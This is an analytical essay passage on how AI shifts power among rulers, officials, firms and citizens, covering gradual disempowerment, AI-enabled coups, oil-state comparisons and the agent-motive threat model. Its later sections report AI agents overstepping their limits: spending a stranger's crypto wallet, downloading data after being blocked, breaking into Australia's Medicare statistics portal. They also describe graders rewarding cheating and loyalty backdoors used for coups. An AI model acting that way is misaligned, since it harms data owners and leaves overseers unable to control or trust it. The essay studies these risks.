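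The best-known evidence on protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared news reports of local unrest with local governments' purchasing records and found that governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, they used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Fine weather was followed by less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software afterwards, so the rulers and the AI industry helped each other.

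Using the weather helps because a local government can't choose it, but this doesn't rule out every other explanation. A government worried enough to buy facial recognition may also arrest organisers or threaten their employers, and those measures could account for part of the calm.

One counter-argument is that repression deprives rulers of the information they need. Farrell and Shalizi cite Yang, who argued in 2026 that authoritarian governments suppress the behaviour from which a model could learn to predict dissent. A hypothetical country has 200 towns, half of them heavily policed, and 50 towns in each half are discontented. Protests break out in 40 of the discontented towns with few police, but in only 2 of those with many. A model trained on this record will estimate the risk of protest at 40 percent in lightly policed towns and 2 percent in heavily policed ones. It will be quite accurate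 as long as the police stay where they are. If the ruler takes the low number as a sign of contentment and moves the police elsewhere, protests may break out in dozens of towns.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), as Farrell and Shalizi report, that a ruler who relies on models will expect the future to resemble the past and may be badly prepared for a new kind of opposition.

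These arguments are compatible with the Chinese evidence because they concern predicting who is secretly angry. That is much harder than facial recognition, which identifies people who have already come out to protest and is trained on pictures of faces, not examples of dissent. A ruler could therefore become better at punishing protests while understanding the public less well. Citizens have less power day to day, but the ruler may get less warning of a crisis.

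Language models may weaken Yang's argument somewhat. A government that can have software read millions of private messages doesn't have to wait for a protest to learn that people are unhappy. But people who suspect that software is reading their messages will be more careful about what they write, and the data will get worse again. How much worse probably depends on whether people still have a way of talking that they trust.

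### Officials who falsify the numbers

An authoritarian ruler has to watch officials as well as citizens. China's central leaders often don't know what is happening in the provinces, because local officials distort policies for their own benefit and have forcibly stopped people from taking complaints to the capital. The leaders have therefore judged officials partly by statistics such as economic growth. In 2016, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared the growth that provinces reported with their electricity use, which attracted less attention and normally rises and falls with the economy. The gap between the two widened in years when a province's leadership changed, which suggests that officials were inflating the growth figures when they mattered most to their careers.

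False figures can have terrible consequences. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

Language models could help the centre by reading every report from every province and spotting contradictions that no human office would have time to find. Farrell and Shalizi expect provincial officials to resist. An official who knows that a model will assess the province can order subordinates to write glowing documents for it to read. The centre can then look for signs of this, so the old contest between the centre and its officials continues, with both sides using new methods.

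The source of the data probably matters more than the quality of the model. If the reports come from the officials being judged, a better model gives the centre only a temporary advantage. The centre gains more if the data come from electricity meters or satellite images, which officials can't easily alter. Officials could still mislead it, for example by keeping the lights on in empty factories, but that costs more than changing a number in a report.

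A central government can also deprive itself of information by censoring the models its officials use. Developers train Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, although the training doesn't always work. Officials who rely on such models for advice may not hear about problems that the ruling party would rather not discuss. A model can explain how party doctrine applies to a local factory without mentioning that the factory's workers are about to strike. A junior official who is afraid to speak up may not mention it either, so the model is worse only if it replaces someone who would have risked reporting the strike.

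### Directions, sizes and missing parties

An analyst can usually work out which way a deployment will shift power, but seldom how far. The result in the example of the 1,000 posts depended on the 30 percent threshold, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for a real agency. It surely varies from one order to another, since officials who would delay a change to a form might also risk their jobs to stop a massacre. When a system has opposite effects, as surveillance does when it deters protest and also hides discontent, an analyst can't tell from the method alone which effect is larger, and needs measurements like those from the Chinese protests.

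The result also depends on which parties the analyst counts. Bullock and colleagues mostly weigh the state against society. In the humanities grants case, however, a new presidential unit took power from an agency's staff and council, and a court gave some of it back. All of these bodies belonged to the state, so an analyst who compared only state and society would have missed most of what happened. Treating society as one party can hide just as much, for example when a system makes life easier for most citizens and harder for a small group.

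In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating AI systems as a fourth party alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems increasingly make important decisions with little human involvement, and that laws written for products or websites don't account for this. They don't claim that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. Listing the systems separately makes sense if they act in ways that neither their owners nor their makers chose. But it can also make people seem less responsible than they are. For example, an account of the humanities cuts that lists ChatGPT as a party might blame the software for choices that Fox, Cavanaugh and the acting chair made.

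## Would governments and firms still need people if machines did the work?

Officials in an agency can stop an unlawful order only while people who might refuse hold enough of the posts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and film studios need audiences, so all of them have had to offer people something in return. If AI does the work, much of that need disappears. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It can happen even if nobody plans it and no machine seeks power.

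### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims. Evidence can settle some of them much better than others.

| Claim | How far can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| The economy, the state and culture currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. | Mostly empirical. Incomes, health and legal rights are measurable, but "fairly well" is a judgement. |
| They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because they run on human work. | Empirical, but the causes are hard to separate, since every society so far has needed human work. |
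| If institutions need less human work, people will have less influence over them. | A prediction. Oil states offer a partial test. |
| Where institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, AI will collect those rewards more effectively. | A prediction that researchers can test case by case, as they have with pricing software. |
| Losing influence in one area makes people lose it in the others. | Partly empirical. Companies already turn money into political influence, but nobody knows how strong the effect could become. |
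| People could end up unable to influence events or even to support themselves. | A forecast that nobody can test in advance. |

Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI and spends some of the extra profit on lobbying against limits on automation. The government now gets more of its tax from such companies and less from wages, so it listens to them. The former employees have less to spend, and the shops and media that served them turn to richer customers. Meanwhile, AI companions and AI-written entertainment make it seem normal that few people work. A culture that left people unable to work or raise children used to die out or lose to its neighbours, but machines that do the work could sustain it.

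How people would fare if machines did the work depends largely on how far institutions treat them well because they need their labour. Retired people suggest that this is not the only reason, since governments spend heavily on them although most no longer have any labour to withhold. They have votes, legal rights and children who care about them. But most of those children have jobs, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. Retired people would not have that support from workers in a country where nobody worked, and no such country exists to study.

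### A strike against the government

Suppose people produce 80 of a government's revenue of 100 and threaten to strike unless it grants concessions that cost 30. The government would yield, because it would keep 70 that way and only 20 if it refused and everyone went on strike. If machines produced 90 of the 100 and people produced 10, yielding would still leave it with 70, but refusing would leave it with 90, so it would refuse.

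People lose leverage well before their output falls to 10 units. If meeting strikers' demands costs 30 units and people produce 80, refusing becomes more expensive than conceding once more than 37.5 percent of them strike. If they produce 40, more than 75 percent must strike, which is much harder to organise. If they produce less than 30, even a strike by everyone costs less than the concessions.

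The model predicts that people would lose bargaining power, but they would not necessarily become poor. People who produce 10 can still win concessions that cost less than 10. Machines would also probably make the country richer. If total revenue grew to 1,000, concessions of 30 would take only 3 percent of it, and a government with even slight goodwill might grant them. It would be doing so by choice, though, and could later withdraw them.

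Votes could restore much of the lost leverage. Suppose ministers value winning the next election as much as 100 units of revenue, and refusing the concessions lowers their chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Refusing then costs them 10 from the strike and 25 from the election, or 35 in total, so they yield. This only works if elections stay honest and voters can tell what the government has done. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that technology might change so fast that elections every few years have little effect on it.

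The model also leaves out law, loyalty and violence. A court can order a government to pay, but it relies on officials to carry out the order. Ministers may feel loyal to voters, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. A crowd can threaten a government in ways that a strike can't, but a government with armed machines can break up the crowd.

Another omission is the machines' owner. If one company's systems produce the 90, that company can threaten to switch them off, which gives the government a strong reason to meet its demands. The bargaining power that workers lose may go to the machines' owners instead of the state.

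### The comparison with oil states

No government has replaced most human work, but some, which political scientists call rentier states, get most of their money from oil and little from taxing citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that advanced AI would give governments and large companies similar incentives to neglect ordinary people. A government that earns nothing from its citizens' work gains little by paying for their schools. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because AI doesn't run out and could replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

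The political scientist Michael Ross provided much of the evidence for the comparison in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that the comparison might reverse cause and effect. A badly governed country may rely on oil because it has built little else. They compared countries with their own past, using records going back as far as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. In some of their tests, it was associated with more democracy.

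Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments took over their oil industries, and from that point oil did seem to hinder moves towards democracy. Their answer is reasonable, and it suggests that the oil curse requires a government that collects the money itself. If AI companies kept most of their profits and paid little tax, the likelier danger would be a weak state alongside powerful firms.

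Oil wealth has also led to very different results under similar rulers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to include Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

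The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the ruler. Rulers who feared a revolt, as in Oman, built welfare states. That fits the strike model if we add violence, because people whose work the ruler doesn't need can still be dangerous. Drago and Laine doubt this protection would survive AI, since a government with good enough surveillance could find the rebels early.

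Norway, the hopeful case, was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already very democratic did not. The oil evidence therefore gives some support to the fear that a government's independence from taxpayers helps autocrats stay in power, but much less to the idea that it would make an established democracy collapse.

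Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI pushed the corporate share towards those levels, the comparison with oil-producing countries would become much more relevant.

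### Would firms drop people slowly or suddenly?

A firm that keeps its workers out of kindness may lose customers to a rival that replaces them with machines and charges less. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, in which the shift from people to AI can be slow or abrupt. When people and AI work together in the same firms, each firm reduces its human share gradually. When some firms use only people and others use only AI, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once.

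Suppose human firms charge $100 to prepare a company's accounts. The same work costs machine-only firms $110, but that cost falls by $1 a month. For ten months the human firms keep their customers and employment stays steady. In the eleventh month the machine-only firms' cost falls to $99, and customers switch to them. Real customers would switch more slowly, out of habit or trust, but the example shows why steady employment is weak evidence that jobs are safe.

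Firms also need people as customers, but this doesn't guarantee everyone an income. One firm can't keep up demand for its products by keeping its own staff, because they buy only a tiny part of what it sells. Firms can also sell to governments, other firms and wealthy owners.

### The American figures for 2026

Labour's share of income is the part of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes mainly to owners. In the United States, labour's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

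Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income came long before firms could buy a capable language model, which makes it hard to blame on AI. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share had already been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Economists have blamed weaker unions, import competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI might help to explain the latest drop, which took the share about one point below its usual range.

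Even that drop may not mean that AI replaced anyone. If wages stay at 60 while profits rise from 40 to 50, labour's share falls from 60 to about 55 percent, though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Corporate profits rose by about $401 billion in the second quarter, and companies that sell chips and computing power can earn a lot from the AI boom before their customers lay anyone off.

By a different measure, employees' share of all income in the US economy fell below half, to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy, including government, and leaves out what self-employed people earn, so the difference between 52.8 and 49.6 percent does not represent a fall in one quarter.

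Both measures are also imperfect guides to whether firms need people. A port may pay its crane operators a small share of its income and still shut down when they strike. A better measure for the disempowerment argument would be how much a firm loses when its staff stop work, but no official statistics record that.

The evidence on white-collar jobs is mixed. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed it in July 2026 in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* He found little sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made certain occupations harder for young people to enter. Better-paid and better-educated workers are more exposed to current AI. In November, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr still saw "relatively little displacement" and some evidence that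 AI was adding jobs.

A shortage of openings for new graduates has other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and higher rates make firms more cautious about expanding. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Some employers may also leave posts empty because they expect AI to fill them soon. To separate these causes, researchers could compare occupations that higher interest rates affect equally but that differ in how much of their work AI can do.

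### When a few people need no helpers

The gradual scenario takes years and needs machines in most of the economy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster one in which a small group, or even one person, seizes a government. A coup normally needs many helpers, but AI systems could replace them, just as software can replace officials who might refuse an order. That would remove a strong protection against coups in established democracies, where they almost never happen.

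The report describes three ways this might happen. A leader could openly insist that the systems in an army or government obey the leader personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly build loyalty to one person into its systems, and later systems might inherit that loyalty if the earlier ones help build them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain a huge advantage in planning and persuasion.

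Open loyalty could arise without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots because of tension with a rival. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots would therefore obey an illegal order from the head of state, even if it could enable a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, including machines that can replace soldiers. They don't need to assume mass unemployment, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the rest of the army didn't intervene. A country could therefore be vulnerable to a coup while most of its people still had jobs. The new ruler would then still depend on their work and have to worry about strikes. A ruler who could replace the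 workers too would be much harder to remove.

Leaders also have reasons to hesitate. A would-be dictator can't easily be sure that the machines are loyal, and 80,000 Hours notes that almost everyone, including most of those now in power, has an interest in preventing such a coup. They can act on that interest only if they find out in time.

### Owners and voters

People can lose their wages and still have an income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if machines earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If AI systems did earn wages, new copies would compete for the same work and push those wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything earned above that cost. Competition also gives firms no obvious reason to let their machines own anything.

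The reply concedes that wealth would become very concentrated. Barr reports that the poorer half of US households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59 percent. If everyone lived on income from wealth alone, the poorer half would get about 3 percent of all income. Suppose they now get 15 percent. The economy would have to grow fivefold to keep their income the same, unless the government taxed the owners and shared the money. Most people would therefore have to rely on their votes for protection.

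*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case when it argues that humans are unlikely to all lose power. A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies. If their AI is honest with them, it will warn them before competition takes control out of their hands, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. The reply's rough guess is that, if engineers can make AI do what people intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than power becoming extremely concentrated among a few.

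This seems right about the leaders, though the figure of ten is only a guess. An ordinary citizen would lose influence in either case, but the remedies differ. If competition is the main danger, governments need agreements to slow it down, but such agreements could give a few owners and officials more control, which would make things worse if they are the danger.

The reply also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-designed system might serve them better than they serve themselves. The disagreement is partly about values. Someone who cares only about results may welcome handing over decisions, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves will object even if the results are good.

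### A loyal adviser for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates to represent people's interests. A person's delegate could read a new bill overnight, explain how it would affect that person's pension and draft an objection. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that delegates would help but doubts they would be enough, because companies and governments would have them too.

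Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but a clever individual can sometimes outwit them because they are still human. If both sides use AI, the company can buy a more capable system and run it for longer. The many copies of the company's system also share one goal, while AI delegates for a million citizens have to reconcile a million sets of wishes. A reader of the essay suggested that the state could give every citizen an equally powerful delegate and have the delegates debate under fixed rules, like an enormous parliament. That would deal with the inequality as long as nobody could bring in a stronger system from outside.

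Good advice also does not guarantee leverage. In the strike model, a good adviser could help people organise so that everyone joins a strike instead of a third of them. A full strike would have won the concessions when people produced 40, but not when they produced 10. From then on, the adviser could help mainly by telling its owner how to vote.

### Is there time to respond?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is less reason to work on this problem now than on coups, because a slow danger gives people time to notice it, while coups may be impossible to stop once they are visible. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, protests and new parties that large changes usually provoke.

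Recent events give Jedlička some support. Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026. AI had displaced few workers by then, so voters reacted while most of them still had jobs. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. People may also have less time than the word "gradual" suggests if whole industries can switch as abruptly as *Organizing Intelligence* allows.

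The strike model gives a reason to act early, since people who produce 80 can demand laws that they could no longer demand once they produce only 10. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It proposes a token tax, based on the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models process.

A tax like this would pay for schools and pensions, but it would also make the government depend on AI companies for revenue, which is the risk raised in the comparison with oil. Paying part of the revenue directly to citizens, or giving them shares in the companies, would leave less of it under ministers' control. A later government could still repeal the arrangement, but this would be harder if the constitution required a referendum, and if millions of voters were used to receiving the money.

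### The dangers of spreading powerful AI

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that giving everyone artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be more dangerous than leaving it in the control of a few. If millions of people had systems that could invent new weapons, safety would depend on none of them using such a weapon, or on a defence existing against every one. Preventing disaster might then require watching everybody, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that sharing ASI was meant to avoid. The argument applies only to future systems, and according to the essay, sharing today's models widely probably makes the world safer.

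Its case for concentration is weaker. The essay predicts a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains secure control of an ASI. It argues that rulers did much of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance, and that an absolute ruler with an honest adviser would have little cause for any of them and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. But no ruler has been in that position, so there is no evidence for the estimate, which the essay calls very uncertain. One reader objected that a person willing to hurt others for a small gain is not a good person misled by circumstances. There would also be nobody to correct the ruler's mistakes, which could last indefinitely.

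Most realistic options for access to AI systems lie between restricting them to one owner and sharing them with everyone. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several bodies that can check each other, such as Congress and independent auditors. It warns that this can backfire, because closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. Someone also has to decide when a system is too dangerous to share, and a government or company deciding alone has an incentive to say that it is.

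## How does this view differ from the fear of machines with harmful aims?

The agent-motive threat model describes an older fear, that harm will come from a capable AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In an AI-enabled coup, the system follows orders, and the danger comes from whoever gives them. The institution-centred approach holds that the main risks and benefits of AI come from how it combines with existing institutions.

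### Why almost any aim makes power useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system would tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, whatever that goal was. For example, a system that searches for cancer drugs and one that plays chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He also argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, so a highly intelligent system could pursue a trivial goal. It could then harm people without hostility, because they were using resources it needed or might switch it off.

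This shows that power would be useful to such a system, not that the system would try to seize it. Money is useful to nearly everyone who works in a bank, and very few of them steal any. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks his own earlier work left this point too vague, sets out what else would have to be true in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

To seek power, a system would have to stick to its plans long enough to carry them out. It would need to know enough about the world to see how it could gain power. Its goals would also have to concern results in the world, over a period long enough for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions. He expects companies to build more agents that do, because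 customers want help with long projects, such as growing a business over five years.

Even then, seizing power has to look better to the system than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking the payment system. She might weigh what the money is worth to her, how much she dislikes the deception, how likely she is to get caught, how bad that would be, and how good her life is if she stays honest. A simplified formula for the same choice is that the system goes rogue if

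p × G − (1 − p) × L − D > S

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of success to the system, L is the cost of failure, D is how much it dislikes the steps involved, and S is the value of behaving. Suppose G is 100, L is 200, D is 10 and S is 50. With an 80 percent chance of success, going rogue is worth 30 and the system behaves. At 90 percent it is worth 60 and the system goes rogue. If training raised D to 60, going rogue would be worth only 40 even if success were certain, so the system would behave.

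Engineers can work on a system's motives, for example by training it to dislike deception, or on its options, for example by limiting what it can access. Carlsmith points out that societies use both methods against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

The classic argument for catastrophe assumes a system so far ahead of everyone that it could take over easily and in many ways. The chance of failure then hardly matters, and a system that dislikes one route can choose another. In the formula, p is close to 1 and D is close to 0, so the system takes over if G is even slightly larger than S. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would be in this position if progress were very fast, but he doesn't think it obvious. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them as guards, though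 the guards might also go rogue, separately or together.

### Harm without a rogue machine

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people usually sort AI harms into accidents and misuse, and so focus on the last step before the harm. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace that decision to pressure to make the car look good beside its competitors.

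Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from an accident or malicious use. For example, if better sensors let two countries find each other's hidden missiles, each has more reason to strike first, even if the sensors work perfectly and neither country wants a war.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) applied institutional thinking to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they think people can keep control of it as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but firms then have to build products with it, and organisations have to adopt those products and rearrange their work. They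 also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

They also doubt that an organisation would trust a badly behaved system with important decisions. The organisation would first try the system on less important work, where a tendency to misread instructions should show.

Farrell and Shalizi attack the agent-motive model more directly. They trace it to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly to Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of a coming "Singularity" in which machines would rapidly become superintelligent. In their view, the real Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, so their case depends on other arguments, mainly that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

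### Christiano's two failures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a position between these two views in *What failure looks like* (2019). The slower of his two scenarios is close to gradual disempowerment and involves no machine rebellion. Learning systems are very good at improving whatever people can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure. A police force could use such systems to reduce reported crime, either by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. As more decisions were made to improve measures like this, people would gradually lose the ability to notice and correct the difference between what was measured and what they wanted.

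In the faster scenario, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because influence helps them score well. They behave well while people can correct them. Then a war or some other shock causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't regain control. The slow failure would make this more likely, because by then society would depend on systems that few people understood.

The table compares the two approaches in their purer forms. Many researchers, including Carlsmith, draw on both.

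| | Agent-motive threat model | Institution-centred approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An AI system, or a group of them, with its aims and options | The system together with its owners, their rivals, the rules and the people affected |
| Cause of harm | Training produces aims that nobody intended, and the system is capable enough to act on them | Incentives, lossy summaries and shifts in power, even when the system follows instructions |
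| Expected speed | Possibly sudden, once systems can escape control | Mostly years or decades, as organisations change |
| Evidence that would count | Agents that seek access they don't need, hide what they do, or break rules in the same direction across many tasks | The same system doing great harm under one set of rules and little under another |
| Remedy | Better training and monitoring, limits on what systems can reach, and a halt if these fail | Better pay rules, liability, appeal rights and competition, and a society that can absorb failures |

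### Is it a category error?

A category error treats something as a kind of thing it cannot be, such as by asking how much the number seven weighs. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that the agent-motive model makes this error, no amount of bad behaviour by AI systems could support the model, because it misdescribes what those systems are.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents doing things that nobody had authorised. In one case from June, a model under test found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something it needed for a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another case, a "highly persistent" model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government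 website that had at first blocked it. That model had also questioned whether this was ethical.

Smaller cases have reached the public. One AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In August the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, called this an example of "goal misalignment".

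An AI agent can keep working towards a result when something blocks the way, for example by looking for another way in after someone refuses it access. A price or a library catalogue does not do this, and a language model that answers one question and stops is fairly similar to a catalogue. The charge may therefore be fair for a model on its own but wrong for an agent built from it.

Farrell and Shalizi note that people have long treated bureaucracies, nations and markets as intelligent agents, although these have no intentions of their own. The habit is sometimes justified. Saying that an oil company wants higher prices predicts much of what it will do, without implying that the company has feelings. It makes sense to say that OpenAI's agents were trying to finish their tasks for the same reason, because this predicts that they would look for a way around an obstacle. The objection that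 this is a category error is therefore not a good reason to ignore agents' motives in this sense.

The word "self-motivated" is harder to defend. In the wallet case, the testers gave the model its aim, and Forlini reports no sign that the model sought money for anything beyond the task. None of the cases Forlini describes involves a system gathering power for a long-term plan. The cases are good evidence for Carlsmith's conditions about planning and persistence, but much weaker evidence about ambition.

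Harmful aims may also come from an institution's rules. When an agent finishes a training task, another AI model often grades the result, and good grades make the same behaviour more likely next time. In the hospital data case, the grader did not consistently flag the problem and marked some responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argued in September that OpenAI's earlier training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that doesn't see the cheating "pays out anyway". WISeR's pay formula has a similar flaw, since it rewards wrong refusals that nobody contests. Badly designed incentives, which institutional research studies, can thus produce unintended motives.

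### Which institutional objections need weak models?

Some arguments against the agent-motive model rely on the failings of particular systems. Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues on language models' tendency to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, a problem that scaling up the models does not readily solve. An agent whose mistakes are random is more likely to break things by accident than to pursue a hidden aim. Researchers can check whether the mistakes are random by giving an agent the same task a hundred times. If it oversteps its permission in thirty of those runs, each time to get closer to a good score, its errors are not random. OpenAI's cases look more like this than like confusion, but companies investigate and publish the striking cases, so they can't show how common either kind of error is.

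Farrell and Shalizi's point that fitted models do worse on rare cases is also weaker than it seems, because it doesn't establish how much worse they do or whether people would do better. A model could handle 999 of every 1,000 rare cases correctly and still do slightly worse on them than on common ones.

Slow adoption has more than one cause. A hospital may hold back because the software makes mistakes, which better models will fix. The law, its contracts or its staff's training may also hold it back, and these will change more slowly.

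Other objections apply even to a perfect optimiser. For example, it could not have determined how the Work Projects Administration should weigh jobs now against jobs later. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Ben Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off."

The problem of poor measures may get worse as models improve. Farrell and Shalizi describe researchers who tried to train systems to make good art by maximising the hours that Netflix customers spent watching. A strong system might raise that number by keeping people watching shows they didn't enjoy, whereas a weak one would do little damage because it would be bad at raising it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which results first improved and then got worse as researchers optimised a model harder against a stand-in for what they wanted.

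Großmann uses the point about conflicting aims to criticize alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. People disagree about what they want, and their views change, partly because of AI itself. Systems that each do what their owners intend can also cause harm together, as pricing programs can when each is designed to earn its own shop more money. This is a strong objection to the idea that alignment is a single technical problem engineers could solve once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group Großmann quotes, wants AI development halted until the alignment problem "has been solved".

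The agent-motive model doesn't need a complete theory of human values. Hardly anyone disputes a target as modest as "stop when someone refuses you access", and meeting it would have prevented several of OpenAI's incidents. Großmann accepts that engineers can meet narrow targets under restricted conditions, but objects to hoping for a guarantee under all conditions. Even rare failures add up over enough runs. An agent that broke the rule once in 100 million runs would break it about ten times in a billion.

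### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending as part of training and evaluating an unreleased model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

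OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old training runs, after its agents' attack on the technology company Hugging Face became public. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or other personal information, or set up continuing access. The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened.

| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
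|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office had not been informed |

On the agent-motive reading, the important event is the agent's attempt to get the data after the first refusal. The task was harmless, and nobody asked the agent to break in. But more data helps with almost any research task, so the agent had a reason to get past the data's protections. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. In Carlsmith's terms, the agent had too little aversion to the steps involved and too good a chance of success. A company that expected such behaviour would have trained against it and watched for it, even on a routine health-statistics task.

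That reading fits less well with how little the agent did once inside. A system that wanted lasting power would value continuing access, but OpenAI says it found no sign of any. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but its account is consistent with an agent that wanted only the figures. The agent's motives also can't explain why it took at least 38 days after OpenAI's discovery for the prime minister's office to hear about it.

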